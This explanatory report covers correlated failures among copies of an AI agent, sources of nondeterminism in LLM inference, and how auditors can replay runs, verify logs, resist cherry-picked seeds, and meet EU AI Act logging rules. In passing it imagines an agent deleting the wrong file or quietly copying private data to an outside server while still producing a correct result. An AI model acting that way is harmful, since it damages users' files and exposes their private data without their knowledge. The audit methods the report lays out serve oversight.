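Identical copies of an agent create a further risk because they can all fail together. Suppose 1,000 copies receive the same request, and each has an independent 1% chance of mishandling it. About ten will fail, and comparing them with the other 990 may reveal the error. If the copies are fully deterministic, they instead have a 1% chance of all failing. The expected number of failures is still ten, but if the copies do fail, no working copy is left to fall back on. *Monoculture Robust Learning* (2026)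 describes the same problem for loan applicants, who get little protection from applying to another bank if both banks use the same model.

Random sampling reduces this problem less than one might hope, because copies of one model share its weaknesses. In *Preference Optimization Drives Monoculture in LLM Prediction Markets* (2026), errors by agents built on the same model had an average correlation ρ of 0.679. The effective number of independent forecasters among N agents is

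N / (1 + (N − 1)ρ)

which gives about 1.4 for ten agents. A market of ten such agents was right 67.6% of the time, no better than one agent working alone, at 70.2%.

Using different systems helps more, but it does not make failures independent. In *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents*, Ron, Baudry and Monperrus (2026) had agents write 48 versions of a program, varying the agent, model and programming language, and ran each version on a million test inputs. A single version failed 387 times on average, and groups of three that decided by majority vote failed 131 times. If all versions had been equally reliable and their failures independent, a group of three would have failed about once in two million inputs. Many of the shared failures occurred where the specification was difficult or ambiguous.

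## Reproducing and auditing a randomised agent

When an agent deletes the wrong file, an auditor would need different records to find out exactly what the agent did, how often it would do the same, and whether it would have acted differently in other circumstances.

| Aim | Example | Records needed |
|---|---|---|
| Replay one run | Why did the agent delete this file? | Every input and tool result, the exact model and software, the sampling settings and the seed |
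| Reproduce the spread of results | How often does it delete a wrong file? | The exact model, software and settings, the test tasks with their starting state, and the results of every run |
| Learn what would have happened otherwise | Would it have deleted the file if the folder had a different name? | Everything needed for a replay, plus a copy of the environment that can respond to new actions |

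A complete log shows what the agent did, even if nobody can repeat the run. Repeating the run lets an auditor confirm that the log is genuine and examine the model's internal calculations at the moment of a mistake. To learn how often the mistake happens, the auditor needs many runs with new seeds, because the original seed only reproduces the same run.

Finding out what would have happened otherwise is the hardest of the three. Suppose an agent rejects a loan application, and an auditor replays the run with the same seed but a different postcode. If the agent approves with probability 0.49 for the first postcode and 0.51 for the second, a random draw of 0.50 gives a rejection and then an approval. The replay shows that the postcode changed this decision, but it makes a difference of two percentage points look decisive. Measuring a difference that small would take about 10,000 runs with each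 postcode. In longer runs, the recorded tool results also stop being useful once the agent takes a different action, so the auditor needs a working copy of the environment.

### Why the same seed can give different outputs

A seed reproduces a model's random draws only if each request has its own stream of random numbers. If several requests share one generator, the numbers that a request receives depend on the others. LMSYS's *Towards Deterministic Inference in SGLang and Reproducible RL Training* (2025) describes a fix in SGLang, a program that runs language models on servers. SGLang calculates the noise for each request from that request's own seed and picks the token with the highest value of

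z_i/T + g_i, with g_i = −log(−log u_i)

where z_i is the token's score, T is the temperature and u_i is a pseudo-random number between 0 and 1. This gives every token the same probability as the temperature formula does.

The scores themselves can also change, because computers round numbers and the order of addition affects the rounding. Suppose a computer keeps three significant digits and adds 1,000, 4 and 4. If it adds from left to right, it rounds 1,004 to 1,000, then adds the other 4 and rounds to 1,000 again. If it adds the two 4s first, the total is 1,008, which it rounds to 1,010. Real computers keep more digits, but a language model does billions of additions per token. *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*, a 2025 article from the AI company Thinking Machines Lab, gives an example with eight numbers whose true sum is zero. Adding them in 10,000 random orders produced 102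 different results.

Such differences matter when two tokens have nearly the same score. In one test in *BlockLock* (Qi, Reviriego and colleagues, 2026), a score changed from 24.625 to 24.5 at the 280th token, which swapped the top two tokens and changed the rest of the text. Setting the temperature to zero therefore does not prevent this.

The order of addition changes mainly because of other users. A server processes several requests together in a batch and divides each long sum among the cores of a graphics processor (GPU). The fastest way to divide it depends on the size of the batch, which depends on how busy the server is. Thinking Machines Lab argues that a common explanation, that the cores finish in an unpredictable order, rarely applies to language models, since repeating the same matrix multiplication 1,000 times on a GPU gave exactly the same result each time. The server would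 repeat its outputs if it received all the same requests again, but a user can't see or control other users' requests.

However, Qi and colleagues found that an Nvidia H100 GPU gave different outputs for the same request even when it processed that request alone. The cause was the default program for the model's attention calculations, and disabling it removed the variation.

A changed token can change an agent's action. When Qi and colleagues varied the batch for 188 requests for a model to call a software function, the model made a different call for two of them. If the same share of an agent's calls were sensitive to the batch, a run of 50 calls would have about a 41% chance of containing at least one such call.

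The agent's surroundings change too. A search engine returns new results, a web page shows a new price, or a test times out because the computer is busy. A replay can avoid this by using recorded tool results, as long as the agent keeps making the same requests.

Providers may also update a hosted model without changing its name, or retire it. An auditor who knows only the name can't tell whether a new answer comes from chance or from a new model, and can check only if the provider has kept the old one. The records should also cover the hidden instructions, tool versions, software and hardware. Hardware matters because different GPUs can give different results even if each one is perfectly repeatable.

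### Making the computation repeatable

A batch-invariant program adds the numbers for each request in the same order whatever the batch size. Thinking Machines Lab tested this by asking the language model Qwen3-235B to "Tell me about Richard Feynman" 1,000 times at a temperature of zero. With ordinary programs, the model produced 80 different answers, the most common appearing 78 times. All 1,000 answers began with the same 102 tokens, then 992 continued with "Queens, New York" as Feynman's birthplace and eight with "New York City". With batch-invariant programs, all 1,000 answers were identical.

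The batch-invariant programs were slower. On a smaller model, 1,000 short answers took 26 seconds with the ordinary programs, 55 with the first batch-invariant version and 42 with an improved one.

Others quickly adopted the idea. LMSYS added a deterministic mode to SGLang within weeks, with an average slowdown of 34%. In one of its tests, 50 trials gave up to 18 different outputs in normal mode and always one in the new mode. vLLM, another widely used server program, offers a similar mode, which its *Batch Invariance* describes as a beta version that users have to switch on. The Chinese company DeepSeek built batch-invariant programs into both the training and the everyday use of its V4 models, and *DeepSeek-V4* (2026) reports minimal loss of speed.

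Repeatable training helps an auditor investigate how an agent learned a behaviour. LMSYS reports that two separate reinforcement learning runs on Qwen3-8B produced identical training curves with random sampling switched on.

Newer methods try to reduce the slowdown. Gond, Kamath and colleagues object in *LLM-42* that batch-invariant programs slow down every request, even if few users need repeatable answers. Their system generates text the fast way, checks it and redoes any part that differs from the repeatable result. *CoRun* (2026) instead pads batches to a fixed shape. In its test, the ordinary programs took 19.4 milliseconds, batch-invariant ones took 88.4 and CoRun took 32.6. Qi and colleagues fix the shape only for chosen requests and report less than 1% more delay than ordinary batching in PyTorch, a standard software library. A company could therefore make only its agents' riskiest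 actions repeatable.

These methods don't yet cover everything a server may do, such as processing a long text in pieces or reusing calculations from an earlier request that began the same way. In *Vosti*, Qin, Du and colleagues (2026) tested whether such choices change a model's scores. The table shows the percentage of comparisons in which every score matched exactly. "Batch" compares the same prompt in different batches, and "one pass" compares reading a finished text all at once with generating it token by token.

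| Server program | Llama 3.1 8B, batch | Llama 3.1 8B, one pass | Gemma 3 4B, batch | Gemma 3 4B, one pass |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| vLLM, normal | 60 | 14 | 24 | 1 |
| vLLM, batch-invariant | 100 | 100 | 65 | 1 |
| SGLang, deterministic | 100 | 100 | 70 | 1 |
| Vosti | 100 | 100 | 100 | 100 |

The results for Gemma may be partly due to limited support, because vLLM's list of tested models includes Llama 3.1 but not Gemma 3. Even when the scores differ, the chosen token is often the same. But operators still have to test a "deterministic" mode with the model and settings they use.

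Qin and colleagues' server program, Vosti, comes with a computer-checked proof that its scheduling and stored calculations don't affect the scores. It generated text 1.4 to 3.2 times as fast as vLLM's batch-invariant mode but was slower than SGLang's deterministic mode. *Reproducible by Seed?* (2026) reports that image generators' outputs also depend on the batch, and that there is no known tested fix.

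*Reproducibility is the New Copyleft* (2026) concludes that exact repetition is an engineering problem developers can solve, and that the open question is which parts of a system need it. An auditor doesn't need exact repetition to measure how often an agent fails.

### What a clean test record shows

If an agent has no failures in n independent tests, its failure rate could still be above zero. The usual 95% upper bound is the rate p at which a clean record would have only a 5% chance:

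(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05

Taking logarithms gives n log(1 − p) ≈ −3, and log(1 − p) is close to −p when p is small, so

p ≈ 3/n

After 1,000 runs without a failure, the agent may therefore still fail 0.3% of the time, or 3,000 times in a million uses. One failure in n tests raises the bound to about 4.7/n.

The tests have to be independent and resemble real use. If the 1,000 runs consist of 20 tasks with 50 seeds each, and failure depends almost entirely on the task, the auditor has in effect only 20 independent tests. The upper bound on the failure rate for new tasks is then about 14%. On a fully repeatable server, 1,000 runs of the same task with the same seed count as one test.

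Before language-model agents became common, reinforcement learning researchers had learned how misleading results from a few seeds can be. In 2018, Henderson and others trained the same algorithm with the same settings ten times, changing only the seed, and divided the runs into two groups of five. The groups' average learning curves differed so much that a reader could have thought they came from two different algorithms. Many papers at the time compared methods using five seeds or fewer.

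*Stochasticity in Agentic Evaluations* (2025) finds that many benchmarks for language-model agents report one run per agent and no margin of error. In an example from *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026), one set-up led another by 0.054 on a group of tasks, partly because it led by 0.300 on a single task. Nobody had repeated the runs to check whether that larger lead would recur.

Bjarnason and colleagues recommend running each task several times and calculating in advance how many runs a comparison needs. A common rule of thumb for the number of runs per agent is

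n ≈ 16σ²/δ²

where σ is the standard deviation between runs and δ is the difference to detect. This gives an 80% chance of detecting a real difference. With σ at 1.5 points, which is typical of their coding agents, detecting a difference of two points takes nine runs of the whole benchmark per agent, and one point takes 36. Setting the temperature to zero doesn't reduce the number. For Qwen3-32B in one framework, the standard deviation was 0.7 points at a temperature of 0.6 and 1.2 points at zero.

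They also recommend publishing pass@k and pass^k alongside the average. In one framework, DeepSWE-preview solved 34.4% of issues on an average attempt, 52.9% at least once in five attempts (pass@5), and 15.5% in all five (pass^5).

Another measure, the intraclass correlation, is the share of the total variation in results that comes from differences between tasks. It is 1 for an agent that always solves some tasks and never solves the others, and 0 for one that is equally likely to solve any task. *Stochasticity in Agentic Evaluations* points out that medical researchers have long used this measure to check whether repeated tests agree.

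### How a developer can pick flattering seeds

A repeatable result can still be misleading. An agent that mishandles 3% of cases will get through a 100-case test without a mistake about 5% of the time. A developer who tries 60 seeds has a 95% chance of finding at least one clean result, and can publish that seed. Anyone who reruns the test with it will get the same clean result.

Average scores can mislead in the same way. If scores vary between seeds with a standard deviation of 1.5 points, the best score from ten seeds is typically 2.3 points above the true average, and the best from 100 is 3.8 points above it. A developer can select a favourable seed without being dishonest, by rerunning a test after a disappointing score and stopping after a good one.

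An auditor can prevent this by drawing the seeds late:

1. The developer fixes the model, instructions, tools and settings, and gives the auditor a cryptographic hash of them. This is a short fingerprint that changes if anyone alters a file.
2. The auditor draws the seeds, ideally from a public source of random numbers that appears after the hash, so that neither side can choose them.
3. The auditor runs every seed and reports every result.

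The auditor should choose the seeds and test tasks after the developer submits the agent, because a developer who knows them in advance can keep adjusting the instructions until the agent passes. A developer whose agent fails can still make a trivial change and resubmit it with new seeds. This amounts to trying more seeds, so the auditor should publish the number of submissions.

### Checking recorded outputs against the model

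An auditor may also have to check that a log came from the model the developer names. This takes less compute than running the agent again, because the model can process the whole recorded text in one pass and calculate the scores for the possible tokens at every position. The auditor then adds the noise generated from the recorded seed and checks whether the recorded token has the highest total at each position.

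Suppose three tokens have scores of 2, 1 and 0 at a temperature of 1, and the seed gives noise of −0.19, 1.50 and 0.37. The totals are 1.81, 2.50 and 0.37, so the log should contain the second token, which has the highest total. It would still have the highest total if the auditor's hardware shifted a score by 0.1. If the log contains a different token, the cause may be rounding when the two tokens' totals are nearly equal, but a large gap suggests a different model, a different seed or an edited log.

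With the wrong seed, the predicted token would match the recorded one about 51% of the time in this example, and the chance of 100 such matches in a row is about one in 10²⁹. The check is weaker for predictable text. If the top token has a probability of 99% at every position, even the wrong seed would match 100 times in a row about 13% of the time. Without a recorded seed, the auditor can only check whether the text is plausible for the model.

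Tests by Qin and colleagues show why the auditor has to allow for rounding. In the comparison that involved reading a text in one pass, the deterministic modes matched only 1% of the time on Gemma 3. With a different attention program, SGLang's deterministic mode matched in only 3 of 384 comparisons, even on Llama.

This kind of check can't show whether the developer left out other runs, or whether the tool results in the log are real. To verify the tool results, the auditor needs records from the tools themselves. A program can make deletions detectable by storing in each log entry a hash of the previous one, so that removing an entry breaks the chain. This helps only if someone outside the developer holds a copy of the latest hash, because otherwise the developer could rebuild the whole chain.

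### What the law requires

*Article 12* of the European Union's AI Act, as published on artificialintelligenceact.eu, will require AI systems classed as high-risk to be able to record events automatically throughout their lifetime. The logs must help people identify risks and major changes to the system, and monitor how it works in use. Systems for remote biometric identification, such as recognising faces in a crowd, must at least record when each use began and ended, which database they searched, the input data that led to a match, and who verified the result.

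Companies that provide high-risk systems must keep the logs they control for at least six months, according to *Article 19 Automatically Generated Logs*, in the law firm Mishcon de Reya's guide to the Act. The European Commission's *Article 26* gives the same minimum for organisations that use the systems. Other laws, especially those on personal data, can change the period.

None of these duties applies yet. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744*, adopted in July 2026, sets two starting dates. The duties apply from 2 December 2027 to sensitive uses listed in the Act's Annex III, such as hiring and credit scoring, and from 2 August 2028 to AI in products that EU safety law already covers, such as medical devices. A system on the market before its starting date falls under the rules only if its design later changes significantly, though systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August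 2030.

The July regulation also strengthens the EU's AI Office. In the cases it supervises, the office can order a company to keep data and documents, give access to its system and explain it. It can also appoint independent auditors.

Article 12 doesn't mention random seeds or exact replay, so a company might meet it with logs that show what an agent did but don't let anyone repeat the run. Six months may also be too short a time to keep logs if harm takes longer to discover, and a log is much less useful for a replay once the provider has deleted the model.

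### When the result matters more than the path

Some developers think this effort is misplaced. In *Non-Determinism Doesn't Matter*, Steven Sklar (2026) writes that he once saw random output as a severe limitation of AI coding tools. He changed his mind because many different programs can solve the same problem, and only the result has to be exact. He advises having agents write ordinary software tools, test them and then call them, so that the critical steps work the same way every time.

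Reproducing an agent's run matters less when someone can check the result thoroughly. If a sorting program passes strong tests, it makes little difference whether the agent would write the same program tomorrow. But a correct result doesn't show that the agent got there safely, since it might have copied private data to an outside server on the way. Some decisions also have no result that anyone can check at the time. A rejected loan applicant, for example, needs to know why the agent decided as it did and whether it would have treated someone else in the same position differently.

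Randomness can also make an audit better. A fixed set of tests covers only failures that its designers thought of, and developers can train an agent to pass it. Software engineers have long used fuzzing, which means running a program on random inputs and recording any that make it fail. Suppose three settings have ten possible values each, and an agent fails on only one of the 1,000 combinations. Fifty fixed tests with different combinations have a 5% chance of including that one. About 3,000 random tests have a 95% chance of finding it, by the same arithmetic as the 3/n bound.

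Rewarding novelty can make the search much faster. Many fuzzing programs keep any input that makes the software do something new, such as run a line of code that no earlier input reached, and then make small changes to it. This resembles how MAP-Elites fills its grid. Suppose the software checks the three settings in order and reaches a new line of code after each correct one. A search that keeps such inputs and changes one random setting at a time then needs about 90 tests on average. If nothing visible changes until all three settings are right, rewarding novelty does no better than random testing.

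Auditors can test agents in a similar way by varying the task, the files or the tool results and keeping the cases that lead to unfamiliar behaviour. They still need good records, because developers can't easily fix a failure that nobody can reproduce. They can't apply the 3/n bound to these tests, because a search for unusual cases doesn't sample them at the rate they occur in real use. To estimate how common failures are, auditors have to run a separate set of tests drawn at random from ordinary tasks.
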